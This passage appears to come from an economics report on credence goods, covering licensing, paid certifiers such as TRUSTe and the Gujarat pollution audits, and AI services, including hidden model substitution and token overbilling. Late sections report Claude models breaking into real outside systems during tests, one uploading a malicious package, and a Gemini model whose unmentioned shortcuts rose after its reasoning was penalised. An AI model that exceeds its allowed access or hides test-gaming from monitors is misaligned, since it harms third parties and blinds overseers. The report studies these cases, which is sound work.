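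Courts can also discipline professionals. Law and Kim found that malpractice cases in state appeal courts became more frequent after states introduced licensing examinations and four-year medical degrees. They suggest that licensing defined the expected standard of care more clearly, which made it easier for patients to win. If so, licensing may be beneficial partly because it makes liability more effective.

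### Where the gains appear

Licensing has produced the clearest gains in services where bad work can kill, people buy rarely, and buyers can tell little about what caused a bad result. A woman in 1910 gave birth only a few times in her life, and if she developed a fever, she could not tell whether her midwife had caused it. An Uber passenger, by contrast, may take several rides a week and can judge most of what matters about each one.

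Law and Kim see a similar pattern in early licensing. The rules were strictest for doctors, dentists and vets, who sold directly to the public and whose mistakes could be catastrophic. They were looser for engineers and nurses, who mostly worked for employers better able to judge them, and for barbers, since a bad haircut did little harm. Architects don't fit the pattern, because licensing restricted entry even though firms bought most of their services.

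This pattern comes from a small number of studies and does not always hold. Dentistry shares most of the same features as midwifery, yet stricter rules for dentists brought no measurable benefit. What the licence requires also matters. In Leland's model, a standard is more likely to help when extra quality is cheap to provide, and teaching midwives to keep their hands clean costs very little.

The gains are also nearly all in competence. Deaths can reveal neglect and bad technique, but none of these studies was designed to count needless treatment, which a licensed seller still has a reason to provide. Anderson and colleagues describe the closest thing to such a count, a study of nurse-midwives by Markowitz and colleagues (2017). Requiring a doctor to supervise nurse-midwives had no detectable effect on birth weight, length of pregnancy or injuries to babies, but it led to more caesareans.

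## Independent certifiers and who pays them

An independent certifier can test the product itself, whereas a licensing examination tests the seller, usually once and before any customer arrives. A shopper can't see whether a toaster's wiring is safe, but if a laboratory she trusts has tested that model, she can look for its mark before paying. This lets her judge a hidden attribute as she would judge a search good. A laboratory can also test a starter motor, but the test doesn't show whether a particular driver's car needs one.

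### How disclosure can unravel

If a credible test exists, sellers of good products have a reason to use it even if no law requires it. Golding (1982) sets out this argument, which he credits to Grossman, in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*. In a simplified version, product values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and every seller knows what their product is worth and can prove it for free.

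If nobody reveals anything, every product sells for the average value, $50. Sellers whose products are worth more than $50 then gain by proving it. The remaining products are worth $25 on average, so sellers whose products are worth more than that reveal their quality too, and the average of the rest falls to $12.50. This continues until only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers infer that a silent seller has the worst product. Akerlof's used-car market also unravels from the top, but there the best sellers leave the market instead of proving their quality.

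The argument requires a cheap and credible test, sellers who always know the quality of their product, and buyers who understand why a seller might say nothing. Small departures from these conditions matter a good deal. If a share s of tests are inconclusive, some sellers can honestly describe their product as "quality unknown", and sellers with bad results can say the same. In Golding's model, they hide every result in the bottom √s/(1 + √s) of the range. If 1 percent of tests are inconclusive, sellers hide the worst 9 percent of results, and about nine in ten products labelled "quality unknown" come from sellers who know the products are bad.

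Buyers in this model still pay a fair price on average, because they allow for the hidden results. But sellers gain less from improving their products, so average quality is too low. Golding finds that compulsory testing can help or hurt, depending on what the tests cost. When quality is fixed, firms may test too much but never too little.

A fee also stops the unravelling early. If certification costs $10, a seller with a $15 product would keep only $5. In this example, products worth less than $20 stay uncertified and sell for their average value, $10. In general, the cutoff is twice the fee. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim point out that certification can also cause the uncertified market to collapse, which can do more harm than the expense of certifying.

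### Why a certifier may reveal only a pass

Buyers seldom know whether a certifier ran the test properly, or at all, so certification is itself a credence good. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. Unlike a garage's customer, who wants her car to work, the customer who pays a certifier may prefer a false pass and won't complain about getting one.

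Even an honest certifier may choose to reveal very little. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can keep much of the gain from trade.

The same products illustrate why. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, its most profitable fee is $25. Half the sellers pay, so it earns $12.50 per product on the market. Suppose it instead gives an identical mark to everyone who pays, and buyers assume that unmarked products are worthless. Marked products sell for the average value, $50, so every seller will pay a fee of almost $50. The certifier earns nearly four times as much, and buyers learn nothing. If some products were dangerous, the certifier would need the minimal standard to exclude them and keep the mark valuable.

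Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) explains that the result changes if sellers choose their quality, because a certifier that reveals nothing gives them no reason to improve it.

However, a certifier may have reasons other than laziness or greed to report only a pass or fail. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to reveal, although a social planner would set a higher standard. The law can require more detail. *Coarse Grades* contrasts the voluntary American Energy Star label, which shows only that a product met a standard, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives a large appliance's exact energy use.

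### What keeps a certifier honest

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, a working paper published as an article in 2005, asked when the fear of losing future fees will stop a certifier from taking bribes. Suppose again that products are worth $0 to $100 and the certifier charges a fee f to publish a product's exact value. Testing costs it nothing. A seller with a worthless product can sell it uncertified for f, the average value of uncertified products, so he would pay a bribe of up to 100 − f for a false top grade. Buyers discover the truth after use and never trust the certifier again. With an interest rate of r between one product and the next, honesty pays if

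(1 − 2f/100) × f/r ≥ 100 − f.

The left side is the value of future fees, and the right side is the largest bribe. The reasoning is the same as for Shapiro's reputation premium. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the fee must be at least about $5.30, even though the test costs nothing to run.

If two certifiers share the market, each has half as much future income to lose, but a single bribe is almost as large as before. The lowest fee that keeps them honest then rises to about $11.50. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. The same logic explains why producers don't vouch for themselves. Ten producers who take turns to sell can each stay honest only if the interest rate is below about 4 percent per sale, while one certifier serving all ten could stay honest at rates up to 17 percent.

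Strausz also finds that the fee may have to be higher than a monopolist would otherwise choose. In this example, that happens only at interest rates between 16.7 and 17.2 percent, so the result seems to have little practical importance. His assumption that buyers always discover a false certificate matters much more. If buyers discover only some false certificates, no fee is high enough at an interest rate of 5 percent unless the detection probability is at least 29 percent. As in Shapiro's model, reputation is weakest for credence goods, where buyers most need a certifier.

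Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's false accounts, lost its credibility and collapsed after the fraud became public. Congress responded in 2002 by separating auditing from consulting, so that clients could no longer reward lenient auditors with consulting work. Strausz warns that this could backfire, because it also reduces the future income that auditors would lose if they were caught being dishonest.

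### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a certifier comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state's pollution control board. The formal safeguards included limiting an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and allowing the board to disqualify auditors for false reports.

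*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Working with the board, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the rules changed in four ways:

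- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. The dust figures below cover readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

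| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors.

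Plants under the new rules also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly by discharging cleaner water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants influence the average, and capping their readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants risked the most from an accurate report, since the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

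The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a better-paid auditor can still invent them, and if plants choose their auditors, those known for leniency still attract business. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They caution that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

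### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a fee. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared these sites with others, using automated tests by the firm SiteAdvisor for spam, spyware and similar problems. Of 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy, against 2.5 percent of about 528,000 sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

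A dubious website has much to gain from looking safe, so a seal that is easy to get will attract dubious websites. Judged by later tests, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 percent of its members in January 2006 were. Fully informed buyers would have learned to distrust the seal, and websites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that the seal survived because some users learned slowly or not at all.

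TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every site it certified had to make changes first. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply with TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

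TRUSTe's enforcement record is harder to defend. By Edelman's count, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, later settled charges that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the websites it certified, but only 3 of its 287 sites in the study were untrustworthy. It required applicants to belong to a local business bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The sample is too small to show that these sites were safer than average, but BBBOnLine did avoid TRUSTe's problem. Its screening was slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman checked. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

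### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before 2008 the company issuing a bond usually chose the agency and paid it. An agency could review a deal and earn nothing if the issuer then hired a competitor, so it had a reason to offer a good grade. Many mortgage securities with top grades suffered heavy losses in the financial crisis.

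Agencies could have misjudged the housing market honestly, so bad forecasts alone don't show that the fees caused the problem. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that offer stronger evidence. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, which a difference in methods would not easily explain.

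In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to charge for their reviews up front. This weakened an agency's reward for giving a good grade on a single deal, but issuers still chose whom to hire for the next one. The industry already had a few large certifiers with valuable reputations, as Strausz's model favours, but that was not enough to keep grades honest.

### A laboratory that insurers needed

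Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has tested electrical and other products for safety for more than a century, although manufacturers choose it and pay its fees. Fire insurers backed the laboratory in the early years after it was founded in Chicago in 1894. They had to pay when a faulty product burned down an insured building, so a lenient laboratory would have cost them money. UL's inspectors also make unannounced visits to factories to check that products still match the sample that passed.

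Fires also make bad certificates easier to detect. Investigators can often trace a fire to an appliance, whereas a web user who gets spam rarely knows which site sold her address. This account of UL's success fits the theory, but it is an interpretation rather than a measured result. Long survival by itself isn't good evidence of honesty, since TRUSTe also sold seals for years.

### Designing a certification scheme

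Random assignment of auditors suits pollution readings, which any competent auditor can take in a day. A financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. The client still could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

Sellers can still fund a certifier, for example through a levy, as long as its income doesn't depend on pleasing them. Stahl and Strausz (2009), in *Certification and Exchange in Vertically Concentrated Markets*, find that certification produces more welfare in their model when the seller buys it than when the buyer does. But they assume the certifier is credible, so their model doesn't address the danger that the seller will corrupt the certifier.

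The people who re-check an auditor's work should not be able to compete for the same clients. Gujarat's engineering colleges met this condition because the rules barred them from auditing that class of plant. Re-checks should also be random and unannounced, so that even a small number can give every auditor a reason to report accurately.

Publishing only passing results lets sellers hide bad ones, as in Golding's model. A seller could try three laboratories and show buyers the one favourable report. Requiring sellers to record every test in a public register before it begins would make this much harder. Edelman also proposed publishing complaints about certified sites. Sellers may still try to influence what a label measures. *Contesting fake news* cites lobbying over whether the European Union should classify gas and nuclear power as green.

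Liability can partly replace the missing reputation. If only one false certificate in ten comes to light, a penalty of ten times the bribe is enough to deter a certifier that cares only about money. TRUSTe's terms, by contrast, forbade users to rely on its certifications at all. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes if they had been negligent. But a certifier penalized only for false passes will tend to reject good products too.

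Without such a rule, the loss may fall on whoever trusted the certificate. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, an American start-up that helps companies obtain security certificates, of fabricating evidence and using auditors who approved everything. Delve disputes this and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, says its clients' reports are similar because they use standard templates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

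## Whether the safety of an AI system is a credence good

A company that accepts a supplier's security certificate can seldom check the supplier's actual security cheaply. Buyers of AI systems are often in the same position, but only some of the attributes that people call safety fit the definition of a credence good.

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, observe that users can usually see an AI service's price, interface and speed, but that its reliability and the eventual cost of its errors often stay hidden even after use. A lawyer who tries a chatbot for an afternoon learns what it costs and how fast it answers. After a month she knows whether it saves her time on routine letters. She may never learn that it misdescribed one of the cases it summarised.

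Judged on factual reliability, the same model can be an experience good for one user and a credence good for another. A programmer can run the code that a model writes and see most of its faults, but a patient who asks about a drug interaction can't check the answer without already having the knowledge she asked for.

Other attributes are hidden from nearly every customer. If a provider promises not to store a customer's documents, she gets the same answers whether or not it keeps the promise. A customer who never asks for help with a cyberattack doesn't find out whether the system would help. Until the failure occurs, a system that wrecks a database once in a million tasks looks the same as one that never does.

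| Attribute | What an ordinary buyer can learn | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price and speed | Both, from a price list and a short trial | Search |
| Everyday usefulness | Whether the system helps, after some weeks of use | Experience |
| Factual reliability | Errors in the answers she is able to check | Experience or credence, depending on the user |
| Which model answered, and how much text it processed | Little beyond what the bill states | Credence |
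| Data handling | The provider's stated policy | Credence |
| Resistance to misuse | Almost nothing from ordinary use | Credence |
| Rare severe failure | Almost nothing until one occurs | Credence, or a very slow experience good |

The economics blog post *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024) argues that most non-experts can't judge a language model's output even after reading it. A free trial doesn't help them, because a firm with a poor model can offer one too. The post concludes that good models would leave the market, as good used cars do in Akerlof's model. Two years later the strongest models are still on sale, presumably because buyers can judge enough of their usefulness to pay for it. The argument is more plausible for safety, which the post raises only as a question.

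### An adviser and a product

AI can be a credence good in either of the two senses that economists use. When a patient asks a chatbot whether she needs a scan, the chatbot acts as an expert. She doesn't know what she needs, and if the scan finds nothing, she still won't know whether it was necessary. She is in the same position as the mechanic's customer, and the experiments with language models as sellers concern this kind of trade.

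A hospital that buys the same chatbot may want it never to reveal patients' records. The hospital knows what it wants but can't tell whether it got it, like a shopper buying dolphin-friendly tuna. Protecting records is also separate from giving good advice, and a chatbot can do either without the other. For example, it might never reveal a record but still recommend needless scans.

The best evidence on algorithmic advisers comes from an online experiment with 1,263 people. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) gave participants an estimation task and an algorithm to advise them, and found that participants could not verify the algorithm's quality. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped them recognise its bias, but they then made markedly worse decisions. Showing them the correct answer after every round improved their decisions, in effect turning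 a credence good into an experience good. Most people who ask a chatbot for medical or legal advice never learn the correct answer.

Buyers who can't judge advice may also pay too much for it. In the two forecasting experiments in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (2026), Hanaki, Mao and colleagues let participants buy stock-price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts or other participants. Participants paid most for the algorithms' forecasts, which were no better than the others, and the benefit didn't cover the price. Buyers in Akerlof's model protect themselves by paying less for what they can't judge, but these participants overpaid. A market for AI advice therefore need not shrink just because its quality is hidden.

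### A market that settles for low quality

Zhang, Li and Bao model a market in which AI firms choose how reliable to make their systems. Two firms compete for users, each of whom has some attachment to one of them. A firm can offer a fast, cheap, error-prone model, or a more reliable one that is slower, costs more to run and has a fixed development cost. A truthful certificate of reliability exists, but only some users understand it. The others choose by price and speed, although they would benefit just as much from the reliable model if they bought it.

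These numbers, which don't come from the preprint, illustrate the result. Suppose reliability is worth $12 a month to each user, the delay costs each user $1 a month, and the reliable model costs $2 more a month per user to run. Serving a user reliably then creates a net gain of $9 a month. The most loyal users would lose $10 a month by switching to the other firm.

If a quarter of users understand the certificate, the average user sees a benefit of 0.25 × $12 = $3. This equals the $3 of delay and extra cost, so a firm that becomes reliable earns no more than before and has no reason to spend money on development. Yet one reliable firm serving half the market would create an average gain of $4.50 per user.

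More generally, let n be the benefit that the average user sees, minus the $3, and let t be the $10 cost of switching. If the firm spends nothing to spread understanding of the certificate, becoming reliable raises its profit per user in the market by

n/3 + n²/(18t).

| Users who understand the certificate | Most a firm would spend on development | Most that development is worth to everyone |
|---|---|---|
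| 25% | $0 | $4.50 |
| 50% | $1.05 | $4.93 |
| 100% | $3.45 | $5.63 |

If development costs more than the figure in the middle column but less than the figure in the last, both firms sell the unreliable model even though a reliable one would be worth having. Zhang, Li and Bao call this a quality trap and attribute it to users' limited understanding. That is only part of the explanation in this example. A gap remains even when everyone understands the certificate, because competition leaves some of the gain with users instead of the firm that paid for development.

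The model assumes that users can't judge how reliable an AI system is, so it shows what would follow if AI were a credence good, but not that AI is one. It also assumes that each firm knows how reliable its own AI system is.

### Checking the model and the bill

Researchers can test whether buyers can verify what they received. Many businesses send text to a model on a provider's computers and pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Some go through a reseller, or gateway, that offers models from several developers. The customer sees a reply and a bill, and has to trust the seller about which model wrote the reply.

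In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model. One cheap substitute is a compressed copy, which stores the original model's numbers less precisely. Software trained to tell the copy's writing from the original's was right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking a model what it is reveals at best the name of its family, and a hidden instruction can make it give another name. A statistical comparison of outputs failed when the provider used the substitute for only a fifth of requests.

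A provider can also learn to recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleaner in official tests than on the road, to show that outsiders struggle to verify even a technology narrower than AI. Sellers can also train a weaker model to pass tests that identify models by their style of answer, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026).

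The compressed copies did nearly as well as the originals on most standard tests. On one general-knowledge test, a large Llama model scored 78.2 percent and its compressed copy 77.8 percent. A customer who gets the copy may therefore lose little except money, although Cai and colleagues warn that compression might also affect safety.

Cruder substitutions do more damage and are easier to find. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 24 models on their developers' own services and used those answers to identify the models behind 10 commercial gateways (*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*). Their method correctly identified 97 percent of GPT-5's answers on the official service. At five of the nine gateways offering GPT-5, it attributed at least 89 percent of answers to that model, but at the other four it attributed between 13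 and 71 percent.

A customer who checks the sums on her invoice learns very little about what she bought. For GPT-4o, an older model, eight of the ten gateways charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied, including the gateway that scored 13 percent on GPT-5. The largest overcharge, 62.8 percent, came from a gateway whose GPT-5 answers matched 92 percent of the time.

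Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found similar problems among unofficial resellers, which serve people who can't afford the official services or live where developers don't sell them. Even researchers had relied on these resellers, with 17 of the services used in 187 academic papers. Of 24 model connections tested at three resellers, 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent correctly through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The resellers' scores for harmful answers were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high. A safety test of the official model is therefore weak evidence of how safe the resold versions were.

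None of this proves fraud, because the audits can identify a model only with some probability, and a mismatch may come from a faulty or badly configured gateway. Passing an audit doesn't prove much either, since a reseller can change the model the next day. The audits also used the developers' own services as the benchmark, so they can't show how often developers themselves substitute models without disclosing it.

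The number of tokens is even harder to check. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that a model may generate "Damascus" as two tokens while the provider bills for four, and the user sees the same text either way. They treat this as moral hazard. In a test with a small model, a provider could add up to 11.2 percent to the token count even if it had to publish the probabilities that would expose an implausible split. With stricter settings for generating text, the figure fell below 2 percent. These results don't show that any provider actually overbills.

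Their remedy is to charge by the character, because customers can count characters. But many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers bill for that text. Customers see only a summary of it, so they can't count its characters. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a single request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens.

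A provider may also count honestly but make its answers longer than necessary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, looked for signs of this at 15 third-party services. They asked each service 20 questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction that encourages a longer answer. If the provider is already lengthening its answers, the instruction should add little length. Seven services showed this pattern. Chen and colleagues stress that the pattern doesn't establish intent, because they could not see how the services were set up.

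These practices closely match the garage's three ways to cheat. Billing two tokens as four is overcharging. Billing for a better model than the one that answered is also overcharging, and it is undertreatment too if the cheaper model can't do the job. Padding is overtreatment, because the customer receives every token she pays for but doesn't need them all.

New methods could make the model and the bill easier to verify:

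- Cai and colleagues suggest running models inside a sealed part of a chip that reports which software is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this cut output by less than 3 percent. With suitable settings it can also keep the customer's data private.
- Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, check a small fraction of requests with cryptographic methods, which reduces output by less than 1 percent.
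- Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, link signed receipts from the customer's first instruction to the final charge. In their tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 manipulated submissions.

The sealed chip and the signed receipts both require the provider to take part. They provide verifiability, as the term is used in credence-goods models. The buyer can confirm which model ran and what it did, but not whether she needed such a long answer or whether the model was safe.

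### What public tests and fleet records reveal

An attribute that no customer can judge alone may be easy for a laboratory to measure. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions with known answers. It calculates how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put this rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

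Differences that large are useful to a buyer, and because she can look them up before paying, the tendency to guess has become something like a search attribute for anyone who reads the results. She still has to read the results correctly. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest, giving about 12 wrong answers. Another answers only 50 correctly but guesses on 11 percent of the rest, giving five or six wrong answers. She may prefer the first model if she cares most about having an answer, and the second if a wrong answer is dangerous.

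The published figure also covers only the model and questions tested. It won't help a customer whose gateway serves a different model, or a lawyer whose questions differ from the firm's.

Records of actual use can avoid the problem of artificial questions. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't judge the risk of a crash from a smooth ride. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles without a human driver and found that its driverless taxis were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

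This is the company's own analysis, but crashes leave evidence that others can examine. Driving also has a natural unit of exposure, the mile, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison. An AI system that drafts contracts has neither advantage. When a clause fails to protect a client, there is no equivalent of a crash record, and the failure may come to light years later or never.

Problems in one setting can go unnoticed even in a long record. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. Its average over 270 million miles could be accurate and still reveal little about how its cars handle freeway closures.

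### How many trials a rare failure requires

Suppose a system fails on average once in every n tasks. The chance that it gets through N independent tasks without failing is

(1 − 1/n)ᴺ ≈ e^(−N/n).

This chance falls to 5 percent when N is about three times n, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in n, a tester therefore needs about 3n trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7n trials in total.

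| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time for someone who gives the system 20 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 410 years |

Most customers will switch to a newer system long before even the four years in the middle row are up. A provider with a million such customers would see three million tasks in less than four hours. For failures of this kind, providers can know far more than buyers do, as the theory of hidden quality assumes.

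Volume helps only if someone notices the failures. If users or testers recognise one in ten, they need ten times as many trials, or about 30n. No number of trials will reveal an error in a legal summary that nobody rereads. Physical damage is easier to count. If some kind of accident had never happened in Waymo's 270 million miles, the company could be 95 percent confident that it occurs less than once in 90 million miles, provided that future driving resembles the past.

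That proviso is hard to meet. Asking thirty questions a hundred times each does not give three thousand independent trials, and a self-driving car's miles on city streets don't show how safe it is on freeways.

The calculation does not work at all for resistance to misuse, because an attacker searches for dangerous answers and repeats whatever works, rather than coming across them by chance as an ordinary user does. A million harmless conversations are therefore almost no evidence of what an attacker will find. Testers have to search as an attacker would, and if they find no weakness, that is evidence only about attackers with no more skill or time than they had.

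### When the developer does not know either

Most models of hidden quality assume that the seller knows the quality of what they sell. Akerlof's car owner knows whether she has a lemon, and Shapiro's mechanic knows whether he skipped the checks. But an AI developer may not know how often its system will fail in ways nobody has yet seen.

If owners in Akerlof's used-car market knew as little about their cars as buyers, every car would sell. Likewise, when AI developers know as little as buyers about a system's safety, safe systems aren't driven out of the market, though buyers may pay for a safe system and get a dangerous one. A disclosure law can't make developers reveal what they don't know. In Grossman's argument about disclosure, a seller's silence is a sign of bad quality, but an AI developer may be silent because it has no safety results to report.

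Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. No customer could have asked for a warning about this behaviour, because the tests had been set up on the assumption that the models could not reach real systems.

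A developer can also misread its own measurements. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, which on its own would have suggested that the training was working. But the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The penalty had made shortcuts harder to detect and may not have made them rarer.

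In both cases the developer still learned more than its customers could have. It had logs, training records and staff to study them, while customers know about the episodes because the companies published them. Developers and customers can therefore be equally ignorant when a system goes on sale, yet have an information asymmetry a month later. Moral hazard can also arise, because a developer that expects to find problems may decide not to look for them.

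A developer's findings about a system's safety may not hold, because the system can behave differently after an update or in a new setting, and may also do so when it is being tested.

### Harm to people who never bought the system

The owners of the systems that Claude broke into suffered the intrusion whether or not they were Anthropic's customers. Credence-goods theory is about protecting the buyer, so it has much less to offer when someone else bears the harm. Zhang, Li and Bao note that the organisation that buys an AI system, the employee who uses it and the person hurt by its mistakes are often different, but their model leaves out harm to third parties.

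Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe how this affects investment. They value an AI project at its expected return minus a penalty for risk,

E(X) − λσ(X),

where σ(X) measures how much the return may vary and λ how much the investor dislikes that. The expected return is a private one. Harm to outsiders doesn't count unless someone adds it, for example through a lawsuit or a fine.

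Suppose a company can save $100,000 a year by choosing a less safe system. The choice adds $20,000 a year to its own expected losses and $500,000 to other people's. On average, the company gains $80,000 a year and society as a whole loses $420,000. The company would make the same choice even if it knew these figures exactly, so better information for buyers would not change the outcome.

Buyers share everyone else's interest in avoiding rare severe failures, since a database wrecked by an AI system usually belongs to the buyer. But the buyer may be the source of the danger when the risk is misuse. Someone who wants help with fraud or a cyberattack regards resistance to misuse as a defect, and an accurate public rating of it would help him find the system least likely to refuse.

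## Licensing, reputation and testing applied to AI

A remedy for hidden quality in AI systems can make people more likely to notice when a developer cuts corners on safety, keep the worst products off the market, or protect people who never bought the system, but few remedies do all three.

### Licensing a developer, a model or a use

A state could license AI developers much as it licenses doctors. A company that showed it had competent staff, secure computers and sensible procedures could then release any model it liked. This would be fairly easy to administer, because there are few frontier developers (companies that build the most capable models). But such a licence would have the weakness that Kessel saw in medical licences, and AI companies replace their products far more often than doctors change their methods. Anthropic would probably have qualified for any such licence before its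 models broke into outside systems during tests.

Licensing each AI model would set a minimum quality standard of the kind Leland analysed. The US government came close to this in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, which returned on July 1. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

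Conner sets out the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, had already reached Conner's conclusion in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

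The description is only partly right, because no general rule requires AI developers to get permission before selling. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request may have been as effective as an order.

Buyers can normally infer something from a licence, but they learn almost nothing from this arrangement. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, notes that the benchmarks will be classified. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. A secret standard can still protect outsiders by keeping a dangerous model off the market, but buyers can't rely on it and developers don't know how to meet it.

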